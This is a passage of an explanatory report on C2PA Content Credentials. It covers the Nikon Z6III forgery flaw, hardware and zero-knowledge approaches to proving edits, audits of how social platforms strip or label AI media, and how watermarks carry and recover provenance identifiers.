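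According to the study, the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, incorporate some of the team's suggestions, although the published summary does not list the ones adopted. Young and colleagues also note that the conformance programme has enforced its assurance levels for signing certificates since version 2.3 was released. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, version 2.4, from April, addressed none of the remaining concerns. The study predates version 2.5.

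C2PA does not appear to have published a detailed reply. The NSA, which is involved in the dispute, had earlier written guidance with Australian and other partners that presented Content Credentials favourably, as a way to establish the source and editing history of media. The guidance recommended reinforcing them with watermarks and fingerprints. *Authenticated Contradictions* notes that the agencies acknowledged that legitimate signers can sign misleading statements. The guidance and the study differ mainly over whether organisations should start using the system before C2PA has fixed it.

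Nobody has shown that forgers exploit these weaknesses on a large scale. Most were demonstrated in laboratories by people looking for faults. But a camera maker has already had to withdraw its certificates after one such demonstration.

### The Nikon Z6III

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware that let its Z6III camera sign photographs to the C2PA standard. The Z6III was the first Nikon product to support the company's authenticity service, which was aimed at media organisations and creators who need their work to be highly trustworthy. Eight days later, Nikon confirmed a fault that the photographer Adam Horshack had found. The camera's multiple-exposure mode could be made to sign a picture from another camera that had no certificate.

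PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how someone got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. The signature was genuine and the certificate belonged to a Nikon camera, but the record of where the picture came from was false.

Nikon suspended the service, then emailed its users that it would revoke every certificate it had issued. The suspension stopped new cameras from getting certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing if its owner did not connect it to Nikon's cloud service. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025, about two months after Nikon confirmed the fault.

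Revocation also affected honest photographers. Nikon told them that their pictures' credentials were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". A photojournalist who had used the new feature on an important assignment would have lost that proof. Nikon had little choice, since nobody could tell from the signatures which pictures were real.

The revocation did not reach most readers because the available tools did not check for it by default, although C2PA's software kit included the code to do so. When Horshack forced the check, his forged pictures failed. He filed a request to make the check the default in one widely used tool and told PetaPixel that Nikon had done all it could. heise online's *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle* noted that other checking sites still accepted the falsified images. More than six months after the revocation, Golaszewski and colleagues checked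 the AI picture again. Adobe's Inspect tool showed the signature as valid and another conforming validator showed it as invalid, but neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

Recovery has also been slow. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) reported in August that the signing service was still disabled a year later. The next firmware update that Nikon Rumors listed for the camera, in October, renamed menu items and fixed autofocus and exposure faults, but the list of changes did not mention the signing service.

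The incident was handled with mixed success. An outsider found the flaw quickly and reported it openly, and Nikon admitted it within days. But the correction depended on software that Nikon did not control. Young and colleagues recommend that trust list operators update their lists regularly after incidents, but this would help only where validators download the new list and act on it. Until validators do so, a reader who wants to rely on a camera's signature should check whether its maker has had to withdraw certificates.

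### Moving the signature closer to the lens

Horshack's pug was possible because the part of the camera that signs pictures could not verify where the pixels came from. Jang (2025) argues in *Signing Right Away* that this is a general limit of signing in software. An application can attest that it received and signed certain pixels, but not that the device's own sensor captured them. In most phones and cameras, the connection between the sensor and the processor has no encryption or authentication, so the processor accepts any data it receives.

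Jang proposes a protected path between the sensor and processor, which first verify each other's identity. The sensor then encrypts each frame and adds a code that would expose any change on the way, together with a counter that stops anyone from replaying an old frame. The processor signs the finished picture inside an isolated area that the phone's ordinary software can't reach. Researchers at ETH Zurich would go further and sign the data within the sensor chip, according to PetaPixel's *Researchers Come Up With Foolproof Method to Certify Real Photos* (2026). Apple's Reference Image feature, which Gregory (2026) welcomes in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, also signs photo data at the moment of capture.

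Young and colleagues agree that secure hardware is necessary, and conclude that a conventional offline camera cannot produce high-confidence provenance. Existing phone protections may not be enough either. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) reports that someone who gains full control of an Android phone can make it sign images its camera never took, and argues that this can't realistically be patched.

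Even a perfect sensor signature would only show that light formed this image on this sensor, which would also be true of a photo of a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* addresses this by checking that the subject was three-dimensional and not an image on a display. That check would not detect a staged riot, because the people posing are also three-dimensional.

### The materiality problem

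Suppose two photographers cover the same demonstration. One takes a genuine picture and uses generative fill to remove a speck of dust from the sky. The other pays twenty people to wave placards in an empty street and photographs them with a signing camera. The genuine photograph now has a record of alteration by generative AI, while the staged one has a record of only a camera capture. Both records are accurate, but a label based on them would make people suspicious of the genuine photograph instead of the staged one.

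Auditors handle a similar problem with the concept of materiality. An error in a company's accounts is material if it could change the decisions of someone who relies on them, so a hidden debt is material but a misplaced ten dollars usually isn't. C2PA has no measure of materiality, and could hardly have one, because whether an edit matters depends on how the picture is used. Removing haze from a holiday photograph is harmless, but the same edit could erase the smog from a picture offered as evidence of it.

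More detail does not necessarily solve this. In *C2PA Investigations*, Bray (2025) examined the record of a photograph he had cropped, dehazed, sharpened and adjusted for exposure and contrast. The samples he showed contain the camera body's serial number and entries called "color_adjustments", which give the internal name of an Adobe control and a setting such as 60. An expert could perhaps reproduce the edits from this, but an ordinary reader would learn only that somebody had made several changes with technical names, and might reasonably become more suspicious of a normal photograph.

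Phones record an image's history in only a few categories. According to IPTC, the Pixel 10 marks photographs from its camera as "computational capture" and pictures altered with its AI tools as "Edited using Generative AI". Neither category shows whether an edit matters, and a phone can't apply the EU guidelines' test of how an edit affects meaning when it saves the file.

People can also exploit this problem to mislead. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, which make authentic content appear synthetic or synthetic content appear authentic. An attacker can make a genuine photograph appear synthetic with a trivial AI edit. The attacker doesn't need to forge a signature, because the editing program will truthfully record that AI altered the picture, and a hostile commentator can point to that label.

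Young and colleagues want checking sites to show the edited region and input thumbnails, which would help here. They also want social media platforms to preserve the record of where edits occurred and let users download the full manifest. In the demonstration picture, the rectangle where the bystander stood covers 5 per cent of the area. A 40-by-40-pixel speck of dust would cover roughly one ten-thousandth of the picture, and a reader who saw a box that small in an empty patch of sky would probably stop worrying.

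The size of an edit is only a rough guide to its importance, though. The apparent gun in the enhanced frame of Alex Pretti covered few pixels but changed the picture's meaning. The thumbnail of the earlier version is therefore the more useful half of the remedy, because viewers can compare it with the current one. In the dust speck example, the two pictures would look the same.

This remedy depends on parts of the record that a signer can leave out or redact. The signer also decides which region to declare, so a program that altered two regions but recorded only one would still produce a valid manifest. A thumbnail of the earlier version could reveal the unrecorded edit if it was large enough to see at that size.

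Neither the box nor the thumbnail would help with the staged picture, which has no edits to show. flyingpenguin's *Cryptographic Provenance of C2PA Ain’t Gonna Stop Deepfakes* makes the related point that authentic footage can be selectively edited, deceptively framed or presented without context. As with the picture of Levy Armstrong's arrest, a doubtful reader needs evidence from outside the file. A signed record can help the reader find the photographer and check when and where the picture was taken, but no change to the C2PA standard would make the record show that the anger was real.

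### Proving an edit instead of declaring it

An edit history would be much stronger evidence if the editor could prove what the software had done. The simplest way is to publish the signed original next to the edited version, so that anyone can check the camera's signature, repeat an edit such as a crop, and compare the results. But publishers often can't release the original, for instance because it shows the face of a witness or the position of a photographer in a war zone.

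A zero-knowledge proof can convince other people that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. For a cropped photograph, the parts would be:

```
Public:   published picture P
          camera's public key K
          permitted edit f (for example, "crop to this rectangle")
Private:  original picture O
          camera's signature S on O
Proof:    S is a valid signature on O under K,
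          and f(O) = P
```

The proving software turns the signature check and the crop into a very long list of equations about the pixels. It then produces a short proof that it could not have made, except with negligible probability, without an original and a signature that satisfy every equation. A reader's software checks the proof without receiving the original. The photographer can't lie about the crop, because then no signed original would satisfy the equations.

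Such a proof would fill a gap in the demonstration picture's history, where a validator has only the editing program's record that the web copy was made from the camera's picture. The newspaper could prove that its web copy is the signed photograph, changed only by cropping and resizing.

The obstacle has been computing time. PhotoProof, a prototype that Assa Naveh and Eran Tromer described in 2016, let whoever set up the system choose which transformations to permit, and it could carry the proof through several edits in a row. Making a proof took about five minutes for an image of only 128 by 128 pixels.

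VerITAS, which Trisha Datta, Binyi Chen and Dan Boneh presented in 2024, handles 30-megapixel images. Much of the computation goes into proving that the signature matches so much hidden data, so the time depends on what kind of device signed the image. VerITAS takes up to an hour per image if the signer was a device with little computing power, such as a camera, and less than three minutes if it was a more powerful computer that could prepare the data in a convenient form.

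Video is harder because each second contains dozens of frames and ordinary video compression discards information. Eva, a system that Chengru Zhang and colleagues developed to handle this compression, takes about 2.4 hours to make a proof for a two-minute clip at 1280 by 720 pixels, or about 72 times the clip's length. That is too slow for a newsroom with breaking footage, though a documentary maker could wait.

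These systems suit crops because each pixel in the result equals one known pixel in the original. Resizing is almost as easy, since each new pixel is a weighted average of a few old ones. Generative fill has no comparably simple rule. The new pixels come from a model that may have billions of parameters and usually starts from random noise, so a proof would have to cover the model's entire calculation.

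Even a practical proof of generative fill would establish only that a particular model, given a particular prompt, produced these pixels. It would settle a dispute about whether the editor used the declared tool, but not about whether the result was fair to the people in the picture. A proof of cropping has the same limitation, because cropping can remove a bystander at the edge as effectively as generative fill can. A list of permitted edits restricts only the methods, so somebody still has to judge the effect.

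For AI-modified media, a more promising approach would be to prove that every pixel outside the marked rectangle is identical to the camera's signed original, and leave the inside unproved. This requires only comparisons between pixels, so it should take about as much computation as proving a crop. In the demonstration picture, the proof would cover 95 per cent of the area, and the reader would no longer have to trust the editing program's statement about where the edit was.

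Some generative tools redraw the whole picture even when the user asks for a small change, leaving no untouched area to prove. Compression also alters pixels throughout the image, so the proof would have to cover that step. C2PA's July 2026 guidance does not require such proofs, so for now a credential's statement of which region was edited is at best a signed declaration.

A proof about an edit also depends on the original image's signature. Someone could crop Horshack's signed pug image and correctly prove that the result was an unretouched section of a picture with a genuine Nikon signature.

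## Does the record survive the trip to the viewer?

The newspaper's demonstration picture left the publishing system with three manifests, but a reader who sees it in a social media feed will probably receive a copy with none. The loss is usually unintentional and happens when software along the way makes a smaller copy of the file without including the manifests.

### How a file loses its record

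A manifest is stored in the media file, separate from the pixels. When someone uploads a photograph, the platform's software typically unpacks the file into raw pixels, scales them to several sizes for different screens, and compresses each size into a new file. The new files contain only the picture unless the software is written to copy the manifest too. Video goes through much the same process, with separate versions for fast and slow connections.

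If a platform resizes a file and copies the old manifest across unchanged, the manifest's hard binding will not match the new file. To preserve a usable history, the platform has to check the old manifest, keep it as an ingredient, and sign a new manifest that describes the resizing. It has to do this for every size it makes, and it needs its own trusted certificate.

A picture can also lose its record before it reaches any platform. Newsrooms publish through a content management system, which often makes several versions of each picture. Many sites also use a content delivery network, whose servers hold copies of a site's files close to its readers and often shrink images so that pages load faster. IPTC (2026) warns publishers that they will probably have to configure both systems and that they should sign every version of a picture. Older metadata has the same problem. According to *Drupal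 Image Attribution and Content Credentials* (van Loon and Jason, 2026), a photograph on a Dutch heritage website may appear with its creator's name on the page but lose the name when someone downloads it.

A screenshot saves what is on the phone's screen as a new file, without the original file's manifest. No platform setting can prevent this, so only a watermark or fingerprint could link the screenshot back to the manifest.

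Social media sites were stripping metadata from photographs before C2PA existed. In 2016 IPTC tested 15 sites, repeating a survey from 2013, and found that some of the most popular still removed copyright and identification details. Some sites scored lower than they had in 2013. Facebook also wrote its own values into the metadata. IPTC observed that one of these appeared to stay the same when another user uploaded the picture again, while another changed with every upload. Facebook has not publicly documented what the values are for, but they show that it could put metadata into the files it served.

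Losses compound with each handover. Suppose, for illustration, that a picture passes from an agency to a newspaper, through the newspaper's delivery network, onto one platform and then onto another. If each of these four handovers keeps the record 80 per cent of the time, about 41 per cent of pictures arrive with it. Survival is only one of the four conditions for oversight, so if each of the other three also held for 80 per cent of files, about 21 per cent would meet all four. Raising every handover to 95 per cent would bring survival up to about 81 per cent. But if any one handover always drops the record, no pictures arrive with it, and in October 2025 the large platforms seemed to drop it every time.

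### Reading, keeping and showing

Platforms can do three separate things with a record. They can read it when a file arrives, usually to decide whether to add an AI label. They can keep it in the copies people view or download. They can show it to viewers, in full or as a label.

Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's content authenticity work, told Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, that many platforms read C2PA data for internal purposes without displaying it. LinkedIn puts a small "cr" pin on pictures with valid credentials, and clicking the pin shows the tool used and the owner of the signing certificate. But the image LinkedIn displays no longer contains the C2PA record, according to IPTC, so readers cannot check the record with an independent validator.

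Keeping the record matters most for anyone trying to check an AI edit. A LinkedIn user has to trust that LinkedIn validated the signature properly and picked the right details to display. Someone with the manifest could look for the edited region, compare the thumbnails, and run a second validator if the first gave a strange result. Young and colleagues want users to be able to download the manifest, and they suggest that platforms explore adding their own manifests when they edit or transform media after upload.

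### One video on eight platforms

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test from that October. The newspaper made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that the file had Content Credentials, which named OpenAI as the issuer and disclosed the use of generative AI. It then posted the video to eight platforms using default settings.

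None of the eight platforms kept the record or let users see it. Only YouTube showed viewers any notice. It read "Altered or synthetic content", did not mention AI, and appeared only to people who opened the video's description.

One clip per platform is too few to estimate how often each one fails, but the loss of the record on all eight points to how the upload systems work rather than chance. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, had helped run the standard as members of C2PA's steering committee. TikTok and LinkedIn had said in 2024 that they would use Content Credentials to label AI video, whereas Meta and Pinterest had committed to this only for images.

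### Indicator's two audits

Indicator ran a larger test in the same period. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about 33 per cent. Pinterest did best on images, at 55 per cent. TikTok labelled only the AI videos made with its own in-app tool. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

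When Indicator repeated the test in March 2026, with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, every platform except Instagram had improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Whether a file was labelled depended on the platform, the tool that made the file and even the device used to upload it.

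Much of this inconsistency came from companies writing the same information in different places. OpenAI and Google put the digital source type in a C2PA manifest, while Meta's image generator put it in an ordinary, unsigned IPTC field. As far as IPTC could tell from the results, LinkedIn checked manifests but not the IPTC field, and Instagram did the opposite. Pinterest checked both, though its software could read OpenAI's manifests but not Google's more complex ones, because the two companies used different versions of the standard.

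IPTC recommends that AI companies write the information in both the manifest and the unsigned metadata field. This would probably increase the number of labels quickly, but it would also encourage platforms to rely on the unsigned field, which is much weaker evidence than a valid manifest.

### Seventeen files from ten tools

The most detailed experiment is in *Drowning in AI Slop*, by researchers at Maastricht University and the University of St. Gallen. They used ten popular AI tools to make nine images and eight videos, all of a person walking down a street, and checked each file for provenance signals. Fifteen of the 17 files had machine-readable signals. The other two, both from the company Luma, had only a visible watermark.

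On 21 September 2026 the team posted the files from an empty account to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, using standard settings. After 24 hours they noted which posts the platform had labelled automatically. YouTube received only the videos, so there were 59 uploads. The last column below, counted from the team's file-by-file results, shows how many uploads had Content Credentials that the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify site could read before posting.

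| Platform | Labelled, all uploads | Labelled, uploads with readable Content Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 (82%) | 11 of 11 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 (59%) | 7 of 11 |
| X | 7 of 17 (41%) | 7 of 11 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 (63%) | 3 of 5 |
| All four | 36 of 59 (61%) | 28 of 38 |

The platforms labelled 74 per cent of uploads with readable credentials and 38 per cent (8 of 21) of the others. A record seems to help, but the platforms also failed to label some files whose records were intact. TikTok names C2PA metadata as one of its detection methods, yet it labelled neither of the OpenAI files. YouTube didn't label the OpenAI video either, although in March it had labelled everything from OpenAI. It did label the Luma video, which had no machine-readable mark. That label may have come from the detection system that YouTube introduced in May, which doesn't depend on provenance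 records.

Instagram did much better than in March. The two tests used different tools, so some of the difference may come from the choice of files. But Instagram labelled both OpenAI files this time, which suggests that it has started to read C2PA manifests or found another way to recognise this content.

A test with one account, one day and one prompt can't establish a general rate for any platform. The researchers warn that uploading everything from one account in a short time may have affected the results. One more label would have changed YouTube's score by more than 12 percentage points.

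A bigger gap for AI-modified media is that all four tests used AI-generated files. None used a real photograph with a bystander removed, so the results do not show whether platforms recognise the source type for a composite or how they would label one. TikTok's label can at least distinguish modified from generated media. Tapping it on a phone can bring up an explanation that says "AI-modified" or "AI-generated", though sometimes it says neither.

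The tests also included no untouched photographs, so they could count missed labels but not false ones, and a platform could get a perfect score in all these audits by labelling every upload. Vít's *Když fotíte realitu a sociální síť vidí AI*, an article on the Czech technology site Root.cz, describes how a platform can show "Made with AI" or "AI info" on an ordinary photograph.

The Maastricht and St. Gallen team then downloaded the posts to see which signals were left. They used the ordinary interface for everything on TikTok, videos on Instagram and images on X, and the account owner's tools on YouTube. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools detect, which in Google's case is a watermark in the pixels. So a person who downloads an AI video from one platform and posts it on another will usually upload a file without its original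 manifest, even if the first platform read the manifest correctly.

### Labels on posts already in circulation

Unlike the controlled uploads, real posts often start without an intact record. For the other half of the study, the researchers collected 10,722 recent posts from the same four platforms at the end of August, mostly by searching for words such as "war", "police" and "migrants", which they associated with risks to public debate, elections or safety. Three researchers checked a random sample of 500 posts against the European Commission's definition of a deepfake, which is roughly a realistic generated or manipulated image or video that could pass for authentic.

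The study found 43 deepfakes among the 400 sampled posts that came from risk-related searches. Fourteen of these, or 33 per cent, had an AI label. The abstract calls the labels "platform-applied", but the count appears to include labels that creators switched on themselves. On Instagram and TikTok, where the data distinguish the two, creators had added about 40 per cent of all AI labels. The share of deepfakes that platforms labelled themselves could therefore be well below a third.

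With only 43 cases, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 20 and 47 per cent, if they were a simple random sample. The posts were also difficult to judge. Before discussion, pairs of researchers agreed on whether a post was a deepfake 84 per cent of the time. The researchers counted only posts with clear signs of generation or manipulation, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts in which they found no clear signs had a platform's AI label, and these could be either excellent fakes or mislabelled recordings.

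A deepfake may be unlabelled because its maker used a tool that doesn't write a record, its maker deliberately removed the record, an earlier platform stripped it, or the last platform ignored it. The upload experiment tests only the last of these causes. Platforms labelled 61 per cent of the files in that experiment and 33 per cent of the deepfakes in the sample, so many records were probably missing before the final upload. The two sets of files are too different to estimate how many from the gap.

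Among deepfakes in the whole sample with available view counts, the median had 160,000 views. Viewers may also miss a label when there is one. TikTok and X displayed all their AI labels directly on the post, but 40 per cent of Instagram's and 18 per cent of YouTube's appeared only in the description.

Coverage has still improved. Earlier audits found that labels depended mostly on creators voluntarily disclosing that they had used AI, and the 2026 study found that platforms were applying a greater share of them.

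### Services that keep or replace the record

Cloudflare, a large content delivery network, can resize a picture without destroying its provenance record. Allen explains how in *Preserving content provenance by integrating Content Credentials into Cloudflare Images*. In his example, a Nikon camera signs a photograph of 8,256 by 5,504 pixels and a website needs a copy of 800 by 533. Cloudflare leaves the camera's manifest unchanged and adds a second one, signed by Cloudflare, that records the resizing and both sets of dimensions, so a reader can check the small copy. Allen also used the service to change the width and quality of an image from OpenAI's DALL-E, and the Verify site still displayed the full chain.

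Cloudflare introduced its setting for preserving Content Credentials in February 2025. The headline figure in PetaPixel's *Cloudflare Joins CAI and Enables Content Credentials for 20% of the Internet* (2025) overstates the setting's reach, because each customer has to turn it on. According to Cloudflare's *Preserve Content Credentials*, the service always discards existing credentials when the setting is off. A newsroom could sign every picture correctly and still lose all of its records because nobody knew to turn the setting on.

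TikTok replaces the record with its own. In 2024 the company promised that Content Credentials would remain on downloaded content, according to MediaPost's *TikTok To Label AI Content Using External Metadata*, but the Washington Post's clip lost them the following year. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026. That September, the Maastricht and St. Gallen researchers found that only TikTok, of the four platforms, consistently added signals of its own AI labels to downloaded files. The Verify site could read these signals. Some YouTube downloads included C2PA data.

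This is useful progress, since another platform can now learn from a downloaded video that TikTok considered it AI-generated. But TikTok's new record does not restore the original one. Little is lost when AI made the entire video, because the label conveys the main fact. If a model changed only a speaker's face for fifteen seconds of an interview, the original manifest might have marked those seconds and pointed to the earlier recording, which a general AI label would not do.

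TikTok has labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated, according to C2PA's (2026) announcement of the company's promotion. That total combines Content Credentials with watermarks and creators' own labels, so it doesn't show how many records TikTok read. It also doesn't show how many AI items went unlabelled.

Platforms can also use provenance records to identify real footage. According to IPTC, YouTube uses C2PA data to tell viewers that a video came from a camera. The uploader wants that record to survive, so fewer people work against a platform that displays it than against one that looks for AI edits.

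### The case for stripping

IPTC, which has campaigned for years against the removal of photographers' metadata, describes C2PA records as "removable by design". Many tools remove metadata for legitimate reasons, and forcing them all to preserve it could cause compatibility problems and take control away from users.

Privacy is the most serious of those reasons. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, relays a hypothetical scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker uses editing software that supports C2PA because her distributors require it. When she installed it, she entered her name, email address and country when prompted. Later she films evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it anonymously to investigative reporters. She worries that the provenance data could identify her even though she has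 not used AI. A platform that strips this data from every upload would protect someone in her position even if she didn't know the record existed.

Keeping credentials can also undo other privacy measures. By default, Cloudflare's image service discards all metadata except the copyright tag. With the preservation setting on, it also keeps all Content Credentials. A photographer's location would then disappear from the ordinary Exif fields but remain in the manifest if the camera had also recorded it there.

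Because C2PA metadata can be lost, *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) proposes hiding user-identifying information in the generated content itself, so that investigators can trace misuse. This mark could remain after the metadata is stripped, which would also make it dangerous to a dissident if the wrong people gained access to the tracing system.

The argument about bandwidth is weaker. If a record with thumbnails added 50 kilobytes to a picture, an invented but plausible figure, ten million views would require an extra 500 gigabytes of traffic, mostly for people who would never open the record. But C2PA allows records to exist as separate files, so a platform could store one copy and send it only to viewers who ask, which would add very little traffic. From January 2027, as Young and colleagues note, California will require large platforms to retain provenance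 data that meets recognised standards, as far as is technically feasible.

Redaction is supposed to solve the privacy problem, but many tools do not yet support it well. Until they do, IPTC recommends "clean slate stamping", in which the publisher removes all C2PA data from a picture just before publication, then signs a new manifest containing only its own identity and the facts it is willing to vouch for.

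This is sensible advice for a newspaper with vulnerable sources, but following it would also remove much of what an outsider needs to audit an AI edit. If the newspaper applied it to the demonstration picture, the public copy would lose the editing program's signed entry about the generative fill and the camera's thumbnail of the man who was standing there. The newspaper could still disclose the edit in its new manifest, in as much detail as it chose. It could also keep the complete chain in its archive and show it to a court or an independent investigator if someone disputed the picture.

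## Can a watermark restore a lost record?

If a platform strips the manifests from the newspaper's demonstration picture, software can in principle use the identifier in the watermark to fetch them from the repository. This works only if the identifier survives any changes to the picture along the way. Even then, the reader has to decide how far the recovered record applies to the copy on their screen.

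Some watermarks carry only a flag indicating that a certain company's AI made or edited the image. For AI-modified media, a flag is a poor substitute for a manifest because it doesn't show what changed. It also makes the "reversal" attacks that Young and colleagues describe easier, because a checking tool that reads only the watermark might report a trivially edited photograph as AI-generated. A watermark that carries an identifier is more useful because it can lead back to a record of the changes.

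### How pixels carry a message

Many current watermarks rely on two neural networks trained together. The embedder hides a message of ones and zeros in an image, and the extractor reads it back. *Pixel Seal* (Souček, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's version, which hides 256 bits.

The software first shrinks the picture to 256 by 256 pixels. From this small copy and the message, the embedder computes a faint pattern of colour changes, which the software enlarges to the picture's full size. It then weakens the pattern where viewers would notice it, such as in a clear sky, and leaves it stronger along edges:

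```
marked picture = original + strength x (pattern x visibility map)
```

The visibility map has high values where people are unlikely to notice a change and low values elsewhere. To read the message, the software shrinks the copy it received and passes it to the extractor, which produces 256 numbers between 0 and 1. Numbers above one half become ones and the rest become zeros. The extractor does not need the original picture.

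During training, the software crops, darkens, compresses or otherwise alters each marked picture before the extractor reads it, so the networks learn patterns that survive such changes. A third network learns to distinguish marked pictures from originals, which pushes the embedder towards fainter patterns.

### How a detector decides

An extractor produces 256 bits from any picture, even one without a watermark. A detector therefore compares the bits with the expected message and counts the matches. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* sets the threshold for detection at 192 matching bits, or 75 per cent.

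If the extractor's output for an unmarked picture is like 256 tosses of a fair coin, about 128 bits will match by luck. The standard deviation is 8, so 192 matches would be eight standard deviations above the average. The exact probability is:

```
P(192 or more matches) = [C(256,192) + C(256,193) + ... + C(256,256)] / 2^256
```

Here C(256,192) is the number of ways to choose which 192 of the 256 bits match. A standard upper bound puts the result below about 3 in 10^15, and adding up the terms gives about 2.4 in 10^16. A detector that isn't checking for a specific message must compare the bits with every identifier in the repository. With a billion identifiers, the chance of a false match is still at most about 2.4 in 10 million.

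Short messages do not allow this. With 16 bits, an unmarked recording matches a given message perfectly about once in 65,536 attempts.

The calculation depends on the coin-toss assumption, which may be wrong. For instance, an extractor might tend to read similar bits from all nearly blank pictures. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) warn in *SynthID-Image*, a paper on Google's watermark, that fair coin tosses are usually a poor model of individual bits. They instead set their thresholds by running the detector on large collections of unmarked images.

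*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026), a benchmark by researchers at the company Original Pictures Technologies, shows how much results depend on the rule for deciding whether an image contains a watermark. The built-in detector for TrustMark, an openly licensed watermark from Adobe, accepts any message that passes an internal consistency check. It reported a watermark in 5.9 to 15.3 per cent of unmarked images, depending on the version. The benchmark recommends testing for the expected message instead.

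That test produced no false matches, but the benchmark had only 85 unmarked images. The researchers calculate that they would need 3,688 independent images without a false match to show that the rate is below one in 1,000. Nobody could test enough images to measure a probability like 2.4 in 10^16, so such a figure can only come from theory.

### What a longer message costs

A watermark's designers have to balance three things: how many bits it carries, how visible it is and how well it survives changes. Making the pattern stronger helps the extractor but makes the mark easier to see. Kazempourradi and colleagues measured this for Pixel Seal by changing its strength and then compressing the pictures as JPEGs at a common quality setting:

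| Strength | Visible difference (lower is better) | Bits correct after compression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 90.7% |
| 0.15 | 0.024 | 98.8% |
| 0.2 (default) | 0.030 | 99.8% |
| 0.4 | 0.051 | 99.9% |

The visibility score estimates how noticeable the difference is to a person switching back and forth between the two versions. People scrolling through a feed have no original to compare against, so they would notice less.

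At a strength of 0.15, all the compressed images passed the test for the expected message, but the extractor got all 256 bits right in only 31.8 per cent of them. On average, it got about three bits wrong. A newspaper checking whether a picture is one particular photograph from its archive can tolerate that many errors, but software that looks up a record in a database by its exact identifier will find nothing if a single bit is wrong.

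One solution is to reserve some bits for error correction. TrustMark's 100 bits include 35 for correcting errors and 4 for the version number, leaving 61 for the identifier. At the default strength, the detector recovered the exact identifier from every compressed image. Sixty-one bits allow more than two billion billion identifiers, so the smaller message is not a real limitation.

Adding bits at the same strength makes the mark weaker and more visible. ChunkySeal, which carries 1,024 bits, recovered 93.4 per cent of them correctly after compression, but only 78.9 per cent on the most difficult group of images. Its visible difference was 0.048, against 0.030 for Pixel Seal at the same setting. Small images are also harder to watermark because each bit has fewer pixels.

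Audio watermarks have less room for an identifier. AudioSeal, an open audio watermark, carries 16 bits, which allows only 65,536 identifiers. When Kazempourradi and colleagues gave random identifiers to 200 recordings, two received the same one. A broadcaster with a large archive would run out of identifiers and need a second method, such as a fingerprint, to tell the recordings apart.

Some images have little room for a hidden watermark. Gowal and colleagues found logos, pixel art, sparse drawings and black-and-white photographs particularly difficult to mark, and they suggest leaving nearly uniform images unmarked. A document scan altered with AI could fall into this group.

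### From identifier to record

Consider a copy of the demonstration picture in a social media feed, without its manifests. Recovery would go through these steps:

1. Detection software reads the identifier from the pixels.
2. It sends the identifier to the newspaper's manifest repository.
3. The repository returns the newsroom manifest, along with the editing and camera manifests behind it.
4. A validator checks the signatures and certificates.
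5. The validator hashes the copy and compares the result with the hard binding in the newsroom manifest.

To recover a lost manifest, software must first read the watermark, but it may have to try many detectors because the missing manifest is what names the method used. C2PA's list of approved soft-binding methods had 53 entries in mid-September 2026, 44 of them watermarks. Each additional detector takes time and adds another chance of a false match. The same detector can also give different results on different hardware. In Kazempourradi and colleagues' tests, some watermark bits changed between two types of processor because each converted the colours slightly differently.

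The second step requires someone to maintain the repository for as long as the picture circulates. If the newspaper closes or loses its database, the watermark will no longer lead to the record. Young and colleagues say that researchers still need to work out how to run such repositories, including whether a central or decentralised system would be better.

The fifth step determines how much the reader can conclude. The hashes match only if a program has deleted the manifests and copied everything else unchanged. A resized or recompressed copy from a feed gives only a weak match, which means it seems to come from the newspaper's picture.

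The match is weak because an extractor that tolerates cropping and compression, as a useful watermark requires, will often tolerate a new face in one corner as well. Suppose someone outside the newspaper changes the words on a placard in the published picture. The watermark still leads to the newspaper's record, which describes the removal of the bystander but not the change to the placard. A careless display would attribute the forged words to the newspaper.

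The watermark itself can't distinguish this forgery from harmless recompression, but other checks could help. The repository could return the published picture along with the manifests, so the reader could compare it with the suspect copy. Software can also align the copy with the stored original and map the differences, an approach that Kazempourradi and colleagues include in their benchmark. The Watermark Anything Model detects which regions of an image contain a mark, so a replaced region might appear unmarked. However, its mark holds only 32 bits, so the identifier would have to be much shorter.

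Recovery can also harm people who removed a record on purpose. In the scenario from WITNESS, a filmmaker wanted to pass on footage anonymously. Deleting her manifest would not keep her anonymous if a watermark led back to it. A publisher can reduce the risk by controlling what its repository returns, but someone using a company's editing software would depend on that company's choices about what to return.

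### Microsoft's 60 combinations

Young and colleagues examined systematically what a reader could conclude when a picture's manifest, watermark and fingerprint give different results. They assumed that the picture was created and signed online in a secure system, and that a database linked all three. A manifest might be intact, mismatched or missing, for example, and a watermark might be readable but lead to a record that no longer exists. They listed 60 combinations of outcomes, 20 of which support high confidence:

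| Manifest attached to the file | Combinations | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Present, and its hash matches | 16 | 16 |
| Present, but its hash does not match | 22 | 2 |
| Missing | 22 | 2 |

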